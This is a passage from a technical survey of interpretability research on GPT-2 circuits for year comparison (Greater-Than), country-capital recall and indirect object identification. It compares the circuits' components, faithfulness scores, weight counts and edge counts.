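| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 | raises years after YY |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 | raises roughly the first 50 years after YY |

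The six earlier heads also affect the output directly, though more weakly than the MLPs do, and the circuit includes these connections.

The number of heads in the circuit isn't entirely clear. The paper's text names the seven heads in the table, which with the four MLPs make 11 components. A diagram on a poster by Hanna and colleagues includes an eighth, head 6.1, for a total of 12. The paper's appendix calls 6.1 an extra head that was not in the original circuit. One figure caption names heads 7.11 and 8.10, probably a slip for 7.10 and 8.11.

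Either way, the circuit starts halfway through the model. The researchers gave its heads clean activations from all earlier layers, so the 11 components depend on earlier ones to process the start year. An appendix traces these earlier steps. The heads' values, which determine what information they move, depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all at the YY position. Adding these seven components brings the circuit to 18, or 19 with head 6.1.

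Even this longer circuit leaves out part of the computation. The queries, which help determine where the heads attend, still came from the whole model running on the clean prompt. Head 7.10, for example, attends to some start years more strongly than others, and rather weakly to 01. Corrupting the queries and keys reduced performance by 15%, while corrupting the values disrupted it completely. Hanna and colleagues concentrated on the values.

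### What the heads and MLPs write

The researchers used the logit lens to see what each component contributes. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally converts the final residual stream into logits. The result shows which tokens' logits the component would raise or lower if its output skipped the later layers.

The logit lens on the heads' outputs peaks at the start year itself, which is always a wrong answer. The heads seem to write the start year into the residual stream in a form that the MLPs can use.

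MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 has a similar effect, but only for about 50 years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8's pattern follows the start year, as the heads' patterns do, but it doesn't raise all later years. To find its role, the researchers separately corrupted its direct path to the output and its paths through later MLPs, then did the same for MLPs 9 and 10. The table gives the resulting drops in performance.

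| MLP | Direct path corrupted | Paths through later MLPs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 therefore works mainly by supplying information to the later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects the output directly. MLP 11 is the last MLP, so it can only affect the output directly. The comparison seems to develop over several layers rather than in a single MLP.

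The logit lens leaves out the normalisation the model applies just before computing the logits. As a check, the researchers patched direct paths and recorded how the year logits changed, which includes the effect of normalisation. They report that this reproduced their logit-lens results, with differences only in magnitude.

### How well the circuit passes its tests

With every path outside the circuit corrupted, the probability difference was 72.7%. Hanna and colleagues report this as 89.5% of the full model's score, though the rounded figures give 89.0%. Cutoff sharpness rose from the full model's 6% to 8%, so the circuit separates valid from invalid years slightly more sharply. The longer circuit, traced back to the input, scored 71.5%, so its seven additional components account for nearly everything the heads' values depend on.

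The researchers then reversed the test, corrupting the circuit and leaving everything else clean. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave more probability to years up to the start year than to later ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov later measured −46% for a completely corrupted prompt. If that baseline roughly applies here, corrupting the circuit alone caused more than nine tenths of the drop that corrupting the whole model would cause.

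This makes it unlikely that the model has a second mechanism of similar strength elsewhere. Weaker backups might still exist but go unnoticed, because the corrupted components promote years that are too early and could outweigh them. Hanna and colleagues did not report a completeness test, which could have revealed such backups.

Later work using a different method, ACDC, found a 68-edge circuit for this task that includes a similar route, from MLP 0 through middle-layer heads to the late MLPs.

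### Inside MLP 10

An MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the MLP's output. Hanna and colleagues corrupted the direct contribution of each neuron in MLP 10 in turn. For most neurons, this barely changed the probability difference.

None of the important neurons computes the comparison alone, and the structure of an MLP explains why. Write $a_i(\mathrm{YY})$ for the activation of neuron *i* when the start year is YY, $w_i$ for its fixed output vector and $u_y$ for the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of year *y*. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron contributes

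$$a_i(\mathrm{YY})\,(w_i\cdot u_y)$$

to that logit. The start year affects only the first factor, so it can change the size of the contribution but not the relative pattern across answers. Imagine a neuron that raises all years after 50 and lowers the rest. It would be useful for a start year of 50, but for a start year of 80 it would also raise the wrong answers from 51 to 80. The model needs a different pattern for each start year, and one neuron can't provide that.

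Several neurons can do so together, because their activations change in different ways. The fourth most important neuron always raises later years. The tenth lowers all years when the start year falls in the last decade or so of the century, where few right answers remain. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for other start years.

The researchers added up the contributions of the top ten neurons and got a rough version of greater-than. Patching all ten together also produced a rough version. Some blurring is unavoidable with so few neurons. A table with a perfect step at each of the 97 start years has rank 97, so building it takes the contributions of at least 97 neurons. With the top 100 or 200 neurons, the step between YY and the following year was much clearer.

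Even 200 neurons are less than 7% of the MLP. Counting all of MLP 10 as one component therefore makes the circuit look simpler by hiding how its neurons work together, but it also includes thousands of neurons that hardly matter for this task. The researchers report that neurons in the other MLPs divide the work in a similar way. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which analyses learned features instead of neurons, also found features that favour large numbers, some of them largely regardless of the start year.

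### Which other prompts use the circuit

A circuit for comparing numbers should also work in sentences that aren't about how long an event lasted. Hanna and colleagues tried several such prompts, and for each one they checked what the model predicted and whether the same components were responsible.

The researchers first tried prompts that call for a larger number and that GPT-2 small handles well. The last column shows how much of the model's performance remained when they ablated every edge outside the original circuit.

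| Prompt | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The price prompt suggests that the circuit isn't specific to dates. The number sequence needs more components, and the circuit retained 90.3% after the researchers added MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Similar tasks can therefore share core components and still have circuits of different sizes.

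The circuit also activates where it shouldn't. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answer is an earlier year, but GPT-2 small predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", although years BC count down. In both cases, the original circuit reproduces more than 90% of the behaviour, and corrupting its components brings the model closer to the right answer. The model appears to respond to a pair of years in a familiar kind of sentence, regardless of which came first.

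When the prompt is a short list of random four-digit numbers, the model also mostly continues with a number above the last one. This tendency weakens as the list gets longer, and with 20 numbers the predictions are evenly split between higher and lower. The greater-than circuit is responsible here as well, so the model may tend to produce larger numbers by default.

On other prompts, the model doesn't use the circuit even though it would help. The prompt "1732 is smaller than 17" should be completed with a number above 32, as in the original task, but the model always repeats "32". The sequence "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" should continue with "05", but the model often predicts one more than the last number. For a decreasing sequence, its predictions are spread roughly evenly on both sides of the last number. In all these cases, the model relies on a different set of heads and MLPs.

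### Calculation or stored lookup?

These results leave two explanations for what the MLPs do. They might calculate which years are later, using a representation in which the years are in order, or they might contain a kind of lookup table, in which each start year retrieves a stored set of later years. Such a table would be small because there are only 97 start years.

A lookup table could transfer to prices as well as a calculation could. In all the successful prompts, a two-digit number follows a prefix, and the model must complete a similar prefix with another two-digit number. If the heads pass "32" to the MLPs in the same form each time, the same stored answers would work for all of these prompts.

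Some evidence suggests that the model represents the years in order. Hanna and colleagues plotted the activations for one prompt per start year in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The inputs to MLP 8 formed a curve on which the years increased clockwise. The outputs of head 7.10 were similarly ordered, but those of head 7.8, which isn't in the circuit, were not. Even the embeddings of the year tokens were mostly in order before any layer had processed them, though 02 to 09 formed a separate group. The heads may therefore just pass along an order already present in the embeddings.

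It is much less certain that the MLPs use this order. When the researchers removed the directions they had found with PCA, performance hardly changed. They also used a method called LEACE to erase from the heads' output whatever a linear classifier could use to identify the start year. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, so most of the ability survived. MLPs aren't linear, so they might use information that LEACE leaves in place. Still, the neat curves in the plots don't prove how the model compares years.

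The failures are also evidence against a general ability to calculate. A model that worked with the order of numbers should find "smaller than" about as easy as "greater than", and GPT-2 small doesn't. But it does more than recall whole sentences, since it has to recognise a suitable context and pick out the relevant number before it retrieves anything. Hanna and colleagues call the mechanism "complex but general" in the abstract of the published version, but in the discussion they place it somewhere between memorisation and generalised mathematical ability, which seems closer to the evidence.

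A later experiment complicates the division between heads that find the year and MLPs that compare it. In *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, Lan and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. They removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal made performance fall below 80%. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 were important for all three kinds of sequence, and removing MLP 9 reduced performance by more than 90%.

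Lan and Barez also examined head 9.1's outputs for individual tokens. For "78", the three highest-scoring tokens were 79, 80 and 81. For numerals from 1 to 100, the head's top outputs included the next number 87% of the time, compared with an average of about 3% across heads. At least one head in the Greater-Than circuit can therefore promote larger numbers without relying on an MLP for the comparison.

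The same head maps "six" to "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", and "August" to tokens such as "eighth" and "ninth". This suggests that it encodes order for more than two-digit years, although it doesn't output the next month. Lan and Barez found that head 7.11 helps to locate the recent members of a sequence, which may explain why it was one of the extra heads in Hanna's number-sequence circuit. But they tested sequences with only one correct continuation, so their results don't show how the MLPs choose among all the valid years.

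### Comparing numbers in larger models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division of labour in six other language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two are Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and the models had to choose between "Yes" and "No". All six were right at least 98% of the time.

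The researchers swapped the two numbers to make corrupted prompts. They then put the clean activation of one head at a time into the corrupted run and measured what share of the clean logit difference it restored. The table lists the three highest shares for each model.

| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
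| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads in a single layer appear to write the answer. A two-dimensional PCA plot clearly separated the "Yes" prompts from the "No" prompts after that layer but not before it. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the direction found in these heads' outputs to their activations steadily shifted the model's preference and often reversed its answer.

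Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 distribute the comparison over many components. The patching scores support this for Gemma 2, where no head stands out. They are less clear for Llama 3, where the gap between the best and second-best heads is larger than in any of the Qwen models. The argument for Llama 3 depends instead on PCA, which separates the two groups two layers before the best head. But PCA shows only the directions of greatest variation, so the Qwen models might also contain the answer earlier, in directions that the plots don't show.

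The 2026 study isn't a direct replication of the work on GPT-2 small, because its prompts contain both numbers and the answer is "Yes" or "No", whereas GPT-2 small has to spread its probability over all the later years. That difference might be why heads are so prominent in the Qwen models and MLPs in GPT-2 small. But the 2026 study uses the same form of prompt for every model, and the computation is still much more concentrated in some models than in Gemma 2. So how compact a circuit is can depend on the model as well as the task.

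## Country-capital recall: early MLPs enrich the name and later heads read it out

The country-capital circuit is less fully worked out than the other two. The closest thing to a hand-built circuit is a short appendix account of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. An algorithm has found circuits in GPT-2 small, but its output doesn't show what each part does. The rest of the evidence comes from general studies of how language models, often larger ones, recall facts.

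Unlike the other two tasks, country-capital recall also requires the model to get the answer from its weights, since "Paris" doesn't appear in "The capital of France is". In IOI the answer is already in the prompt, and in Greater-Than the prompt at least contains the number that the answer must exceed.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues ran path patching on 200 pairs of countries, drawn from 47 whose names and capitals are each a single token in GPT-2 Medium. They needed only two rounds. In the first, they patched each component's direct path to the logits at "is", and most of the components that mattered were heads attending to the country. In the second, they patched these heads' queries, keys and values. The values at the country's position had the greatest effect, and they depended mostly on MLPs in earlier layers, especially MLP 0.

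For "The capital of France is", the circuit works like this:

1. At "France", MLPs 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 build up a representation of the country.
2. At "is", heads 14.7, 15.0, 16.2, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 and 21.12 attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris".

That makes 16 components. The paper places the MLPs in the early layers, but layers 9 to 14 are in the middle of a 24-layer model. The two stages also overlap slightly, since head 14.7 runs before MLP 14 and can't use its output.

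The circuit doesn't explain how the model detects that the prompt requires a capital. Some mechanism must make the heads promote "Paris" over "French" or "Europe", but patching can easily miss it because both prompts in a pair require a capital. Patching similarly misses the shared century in Greater-Than.

The appendix also reports no test of sufficiency, so this circuit has no faithfulness score to compare with those for IOI and Greater-Than. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for which components belong in a circuit. Heads 15.14 and 17.4, for instance, also contribute to the capital's logit, but less strongly, and are not on the list. The 16 listed components are therefore the ones with the clearest effects, and a circuit that passed a faithfulness test might be larger or smaller.

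Four of the seven heads also act as name movers in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit. Name movers copy the token they attend to, but copying "France" would give the wrong answer here. Either the residual stream at "France" already contains information about Paris that the heads can pass on, or the heads' own weights map the country to its capital.

### Enrichment and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found evidence for both steps. They studied the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". The prompts cover many kinds of facts, so the results describe factual recall in general.

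The researchers first examined what information about the subject is present in the residual stream at the last token of its name. They applied the logit lens there, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50% in the upper layers. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had run, it was about 4% in GPT-2. They call this build-up enrichment.

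Most of this enrichment seems to come from MLPs. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Zeroing layers may do some general damage, but the researchers zeroed both kinds in the same way, and the gap is large.

Next, the final position extracts the required fact from the enriched subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject in a window of nine middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Part of this drop was an artefact, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt disrupts GPT-2 whatever that token is. With attention to the first token left intact, the drop was up to 40%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability when done in earlier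 layers. The final position therefore appears to receive information about the relation before it extracts the fact from the subject.

The researchers tested whether attention delivers the answer itself by checking whether the top token in an attention layer's output at the final position matched the model's prediction. It matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs at that position. The attention figure fell to about 30% when the final position couldn't attend to the subject, and to about 32% when it couldn't attend to the other words.

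The heads do more than copy the most prominent word in the subject's representation. When attention extracted the right answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. This is in the top 2% of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, well above chance but far from first. The enrichment still matters, because giving the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject lowered the extraction rate by up to half. Using the representation from just after the first layer recovered much of that loss, which fits the importance of MLP 0 in the GPT-2 Medium circuit.

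### Where the facts are

An MLP can work as a kind of memory. Each neuron's input weights act as a key that determines which inputs activate it, and its fixed output vector acts as the stored value. If some keys respond to "France", their values can add information about France.

In the examples that Geva and colleagues give, individual neurons seem to represent topics rather than specific facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, a strongly active neuron in an early layer promotes "League", "Hockey" and "ESPN". For an Indian spiritual teacher, another promotes "Punjab", "Gandhi" and "Hindi". A specific fact would then need a combination of neurons. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common such cases are.

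The division into MLPs that store associations and heads that read them out is only roughly right, because attention heads store some associations too. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the researchers found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject to the answer. These mappings involved 150 heads. One upper-layer head maps "Korea" to "Seoul", "Norwegian" to "Oslo" and "Japanese" to "Tokyo", among many other pairs.

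Where a model stores facts may also depend on its family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen-type models store factual associations more in their attention layers.

### A late MLP may finish the job

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who described the 16-component circuit, had earlier given a rather different account of how the same model recalls capitals. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), they asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland after showing it a solved example about France. Under the logit lens, the top token at the final position was "Poland" after layer 18 and became "Warsaw" once MLP 19 added its output.

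The researchers saved this output vector and inserted it into prompts unrelated to capitals, such as a repeating string of the words "table mug free China". Normally, the model continues the pattern with "China". When the saved vector replaced the outputs of MLPs 18 to 23, the top prediction became "Beijing" instead. The vector seems to encode something like "go from a country to its capital", whatever the country is.

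On a set of 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd (judging by the mean reciprocal rank), and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, perhaps because GPT-2 Medium encodes the less famous capitals only weakly. Although the vector came from a single prompt, it also raised the capitals of US states from about 17th place to 4th.

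Why is MLP 19 missing from the later circuit? The prompts differ, since one study used a question with a solved example and the other a plain sentence. There is also a reason to expect path patching to miss such a component. Suppose MLP 19 adds the same vector *o* for every country. Write $x_c$ for the rest of the residual stream at the final position when the country is *c*, and $u_y$ for the vector that gives the logit of token *y*. Ignoring normalisation, the logit difference between Paris and Warsaw is

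$$x_c\cdot(u_{\text{Paris}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}})+o\cdot(u_{\text{Paris}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}}).$$

Replacing France with Poland changes only the first term. The corrupted run would have the same *o*, so patching MLP 19 would have no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. This shared vector could make capitals in general score higher than "France" and other words, while the country's own representation determines which capital scores highest. Circuits found by swapping countries describe only how the model selects the particular capital.

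### What GPT-2 small does

In GPT-2 small, both accounts seem partly true. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) put 15 countries into 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The logit lens shows the country's name emerging at the final position in layer 9 and the capital overtaking it in layer 10. Heads 9.8 and 10.0 have the strongest positive direct effect on the answer. Both attend to the country and write its name into the final position.

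Head 9.8 also does some of the conversion from country to capital. When the researchers passed the country's representation through the head's weights, the correct capital appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. This worked for some capitals even when the input was the country's plain embedding. Head 10.0 cannot do this conversion. It is active in many tasks, including IOI, where it is one of the name movers. Lv and colleagues think it amplifies whichever answer already scores highest.

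They attribute the final step to a late MLP. To separate what an MLP adds from what it only strengthens or weakens, they approximated its output as a weighted sum of the incoming residual stream and the outputs of the heads in the same layer, plus a constant vector. The constant represents the MLP's own contribution, and in a late layer it pushes the residual stream towards the capital. It is the same for every country, so it resembles the reusable vector in GPT-2 Medium. But the researchers fitted it only to prompts that call for capitals, so it doesn't show how the MLP detects that a prompt calls for one.

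*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns country-capital recall to yet another head, 8.11, from among the components it tested. Its method looks for components whose gradients have a consistent structure across paraphrases of the same prompt, so it doesn't need a corrupted version of the prompt. Head 8.11 also helps the model link people to countries and has smaller roles in other tasks, including Greater-Than, whose hand-built circuit contains it.

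This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for 9.8 and 10.0, which come from direct paths to the output, because much of the effect of a head in layer 8 could come through later components. But the disagreement shows that the list of heads is still unsettled, even for a model this small.

The components specific to recalling capitals may be few, but they depend on general components that a full circuit also has to include. Zhang and colleagues, who describe factual recall as highly localised, kept only the directions in the residual stream associated with a chosen set of components and measured how much this raised the logit difference. Head 8.11 alone raised it by 0.40 on country-capital prompts, while a set of nine components that serve all twelve of their tasks raised it by 1.47. Nearly all of those nine are in the first three layers.

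### One route for many facts

The GPT-2 Medium circuit has seven reading heads for 47 countries, so the heads can't be dividing the countries up one by one. A little algebra shows how they can share the work. If a head at the final position attends to the country with weight α, its direct contribution to the logit of token *y* is roughly

$$\alpha\,u_y^{\top}W h_c,$$

where $h_c$ is the residual stream at the country's position and *W* combines the head's value and output matrices. The matrix *W* is the same for every country. What changes is $h_c$, which the MLPs have filled with information about that country in particular.

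If the MLPs always write the capital in the same format, for example in one group of directions, with the language and the continent in others, a head that reads the first group will find "Paris" at "France" and "Warsaw" at "Poland" without storing either fact. Changing what the MLPs write at "France" would not affect the answer for Poland, but damaging the head would affect both countries. Separate facts can share one readout route in this way as long as the format is consistent. The reusable vector in GPT-2 Medium suggests that the model represents countries and capitals with some regularity.

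Real heads probably read less cleanly than that. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that recall is additive, with some heads responding mainly to the subject, others to the relation and others to both. One head might raise "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and another might raise "Paris", "Warsaw" and "Beijing". Neither head identifies the answer alone, but their contributions to "Paris" add up. This could explain why the circuit has seven heads when a single head that read cleanly would be enough.

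Recalling a memorised fact is also partly distinct from copying text, even where the same heads are involved. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tests this by giving models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital. According to the summary in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), some heads promote the city in the prompt and others promote the memorised one, so the two answers compete.

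The circuit's size is a poor measure of how many facts it stores, because an MLP counts as one component whether its neurons help store one capital or all of them. Whether more facts would eventually require more components is a separate question.

### From capital to country and back

Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small both on naming a country's capital ("Albania, whose capital") and on naming the country from its capital ("Tirana, the capital of"). The model does about equally well in both directions, with an average logit difference of 6.78 for capitals and 6.12 for countries.

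For each direction, the researchers took an automatically found circuit that was at least 85% faithful. They measured overlap as the number of parts the two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. The overlap was at least about 0.6 for components and about 0.4 for edges. If two circuits are the same size, an edge overlap of 0.4 means each shares about 57% of its edges with the other. Most other pairs of tasks in the study had an edge overlap of only 0.05 to 0.15.

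Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other's task, because two circuits can share many edges without sharing the few that matter most. Both circuits did well, which suggests that the shared edges include most of the important ones.

The word order of the prompts probably contributes to this pattern. In both directions the name comes first, and GPT-2 can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so its processing of "Albania" or "Tirana" can't depend on which fact the prompt will require. The MLPs have to enrich the name with whatever information they associate with it, and the relevant fact can only be selected at later words. In "The capital of France is", by contrast, "capital" comes before the country, so the model can already use it when processing "France".

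The overlap is notable because language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often do not learn that "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. A model trained on many statements that Tirana is the capital of Albania could still be unable to name Albania's capital. This suggests that models store the two directions as separate facts, and if so, they might also have used separate circuits to retrieve them.

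Hanna and colleagues point out that GPT-2 small has probably seen both directions in training, so its success doesn't contradict the reversal curse. Their result also shows that two facts can use much the same circuit even though the model may have had to learn them separately. "Tirana" and "Albania" could activate different neurons in the same MLP, and the circuit would still contain the same edge for both.

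The weights of attention heads allow the same arrangement. In the analysis by Geva and colleagues, the strength of a head's mapping from token *a* to token *b* is $e_b^{\top}We_a$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the tokens' embeddings. The strength of the reverse mapping is $e_a^{\top}We_b$, which can be different, so a head can link a country to its capital without linking the capital back. However, one head in the largest GPT-2 holds an association in both directions, with "Illinois" to "Chicago" and "Chicago" to "Illinois" both among its strongest mappings. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, so this head connects places more loosely than the task requires.

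## The three circuits on one scale

The published circuits have 26 heads for IOI, 11 or 12 components for Greater-Than and 16 components for country-capital recall. These numbers don't give a ranking, because the IOI count leaves out MLPs and the country-capital count comes from a larger model. A fair comparison fixes the model, the unit, the kind of ablation and the faithfulness target before counting. The size of a task's circuit at a target τ is then

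$$N(\tau)=\min\{\,|C| : \text{faithfulness}(C)\ge \tau\,\},$$

where |C| is the number of units in the circuit *C*. One can also fix the size instead and compare how faithful the circuits are. In practice, *N*(τ) is the size of the smallest circuit that a particular method found.

### Why the published counts don't compare

The hand-built circuits for IOI and Greater-Than both come from GPT-2 small, but their units differ. The 26 IOI heads are 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position. The first percentage is about 16 times the second because the circuit uses each head at just one position and an IOI prompt is roughly 16 tokens long. Greater-Than prompts have 12 tokens, and all 11 components of that circuit act at the last one. They are 7% of the model's components but only 0.6% of its pairs of component and position. Comparing 18% with 0.6% is not meaningful,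 because only the second percentage takes token positions into account.

The tests also differ, since Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with averages, while the Greater-Than researchers patched individual paths. The faithfulness scores, 87% for IOI and 89.5% for Greater-Than, are both plain ratios of the circuit's score to the full model's. Correcting for the corrupted score would raise the Greater-Than figure to about 93%, if the later baseline of −0.46 applies to it. The IOI figure would hardly change, because the corrupted baseline for that task is close to zero. The Greater-Than circuit could therefore probably lose a little more before it dropped to the level of the IOI circuit.

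Each test leaves some parts of the model running that aren't counted in the circuit. All 12 MLPs stayed on in the IOI tests. In the Greater-Than test, the heads received clean input from every earlier layer, and tracing their values back to the model's input added seven components.

### Counting weights

A component count treats a head and an MLP as equals, although an MLP is far larger. In GPT-2 small, a head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, for its queries, keys, values and output. An MLP has two matrices of 768 × 3,072. Ignoring the small bias terms, that makes

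$$4\times768\times64=196{,}608 \quad\text{and}\quad 2\times768\times3072=4{,}718{,}592$$

weights, so one MLP has as many as 24 heads. All 156 components together have 84.9 million.

| Parts counted | Weights (millions) | Share of all component weights |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, 13-head version | 2.6 | 3% |
| IOI, 26 heads | 5.1 | 6% |
| Greater-Than, 7 heads and 4 MLPs | 20.3 | 24% |
| Greater-Than traced back to the input, 10 heads and 8 MLPs | 39.7 | 47% |
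| IOI, 26 heads and all 12 MLPs | 61.7 | 73% |

The IOI circuit has more parts than the Greater-Than circuit, 26 to 11, but the Greater-Than circuit has about four times as many weights. If the IOI circuit also includes the MLPs that its tests left intact, it has three times as many weights as the Greater-Than circuit.

Counting all 12 MLPs may overstate the IOI circuit's size, since removing any one of the last 11 had little effect. But even with only four MLPs, the IOI circuit would have 24.0 million weights, more than the 20.3 million of the shorter Greater-Than circuit. With three, it would have 19.3 million, slightly fewer. It would need at least eight to exceed the longer Greater-Than circuit. Which circuit has more weights therefore depends on how many MLPs IOI uses, and the ablations by Wang and colleagues don't establish that number.

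### Three circuits in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues applied path patching to all three tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads and 24 MLPs. This removes the difference between models and most of the difference between methods.

The search for the Greater-Than circuit used 200 prompts and the probability difference. It started at the output, where MLPs had the largest direct effects, and continued backwards at the final position. Heads 5.8, 6.1 and 6.15 feed into six later heads (7.2, 9.9, 11.1, 11.5, 13.12 and 14.14) and into MLPs 14 and 15. These feed into MLPs 17 to 23, which do most of the comparison. Several of the heads are induction heads. The prompt contains "17" followed by "32" and ends in "17", so a head that attends to whatever followed the earlier "17" finds the start year.

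That makes nine heads and nine MLPs, compared with seven and four in GPT-2 small. The circuit is larger but makes up a smaller share of the model's components, 4.4% instead of 7.1%.

For IOI, the researchers patched only paths between heads and let the MLPs recompute, as Wang and colleagues had done. At each stage of patching, they kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects. They compared the result with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model has to name the colour of one of several objects listed in the prompt. The IOI circuit has 29 heads, 25 of which are also in the Colored Objects circuit. The Colored Objects circuit has three other heads.

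| Task | Heads | MLPs | Share of 408 components | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 9 | 9 | 4.4% | 77.9 |
| Country-capital | 7 | 9 | 3.9% | 77.3 |
| IOI | 29 | not counted | 7.1% | 7.6 |

The Greater-Than and country-capital recall circuits have 18 and 16 components, respectively, and nearly the same number of weights. Each circuit includes nine MLPs, which account for nearly all of its weights because an MLP in this model has 32 times as many weights as a head.

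The 29 heads for IOI are harder to interpret, because the cut-off largely determines the number. It selects two per cent of the 384 heads at each stage, or about eight, whether or not the task needs that many. The same cut-off gave 28 heads for Colored Objects. The researchers chose the parts for the other two tasks by looking for the clearest effects, so the rule for membership differs slightly even within one paper.

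### What the circuits share

The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares three of its 18 components with the IOI circuit, and the country-capital circuit shares four of its 16. Merullo and colleagues give these overlaps as 17% and 25%. All seven shared components are heads, because the IOI circuit contains no MLPs. Among heads alone, the overlap is three of nine for Greater-Than and four of seven for country-capital recall.

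The shared heads have fairly general functions. In Greater-Than, they are the induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, which respond to a repeated pattern in either task. In country-capital recall, they are name movers.

Counting one or two heads differently changes these figures noticeably. The overlap count for Greater-Than has head 14.14 as shared with Colored Objects but not with IOI, although the paper's appendix lists it among the strongest IOI movers. Counting it as shared with IOI would raise the overlap from three to four. Adding the two weaker heads that also promote the capital, 15.14 and 17.4, would give country-capital recall six shared components out of 18, or 33%.

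The Greater-Than and country-capital circuits are similar in size, but only one of their 33 distinct components, MLP 14, appears in both. Even this overlap is weak, because the Greater-Than circuit uses MLP 14 at the final position and the country-capital circuit uses it at the country's name.

The automatic circuits in GPT-2 small overlap much more. Hanna and colleagues report that the circuits for any two of their tasks share at least about a quarter of their combined components. One likely reason is that an automatic circuit has to connect back to the input, so it includes early parts that many tasks need. For example, the edge from the input to MLP 0 is often crucial. By contrast, the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Medium contains nothing before layer 5.

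### From components to edges

Edges are a better common unit, because heads and MLPs both have incoming and outgoing edges. A first step is to count every edge in the standard graph between the parts on each hand-built list, including edges from the input embedding and to the output. This count is an upper limit, since the real circuit may use only some of these edges.

| Model | Circuit | Components | Possible edges |
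|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 11 | 130 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than traced back to the input | 18 | 343 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, heads only | 26 | 990 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI with all MLPs | 38 | 1,770 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Greater-Than | 18 | 274 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Country-capital | 16 | 330 |

IOI has the most possible edges whether or not we count its MLPs. In GPT-2 Medium, Greater-Than has more components than country-capital recall but fewer possible edges. The order of heads and MLPs explains this, because an edge into a head counts three times and an edge into an MLP counts once. In country-capital recall, MLPs come first and feed into heads, while in Greater-Than the heads come first and feed into MLPs.

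### Edges at 85% faithfulness

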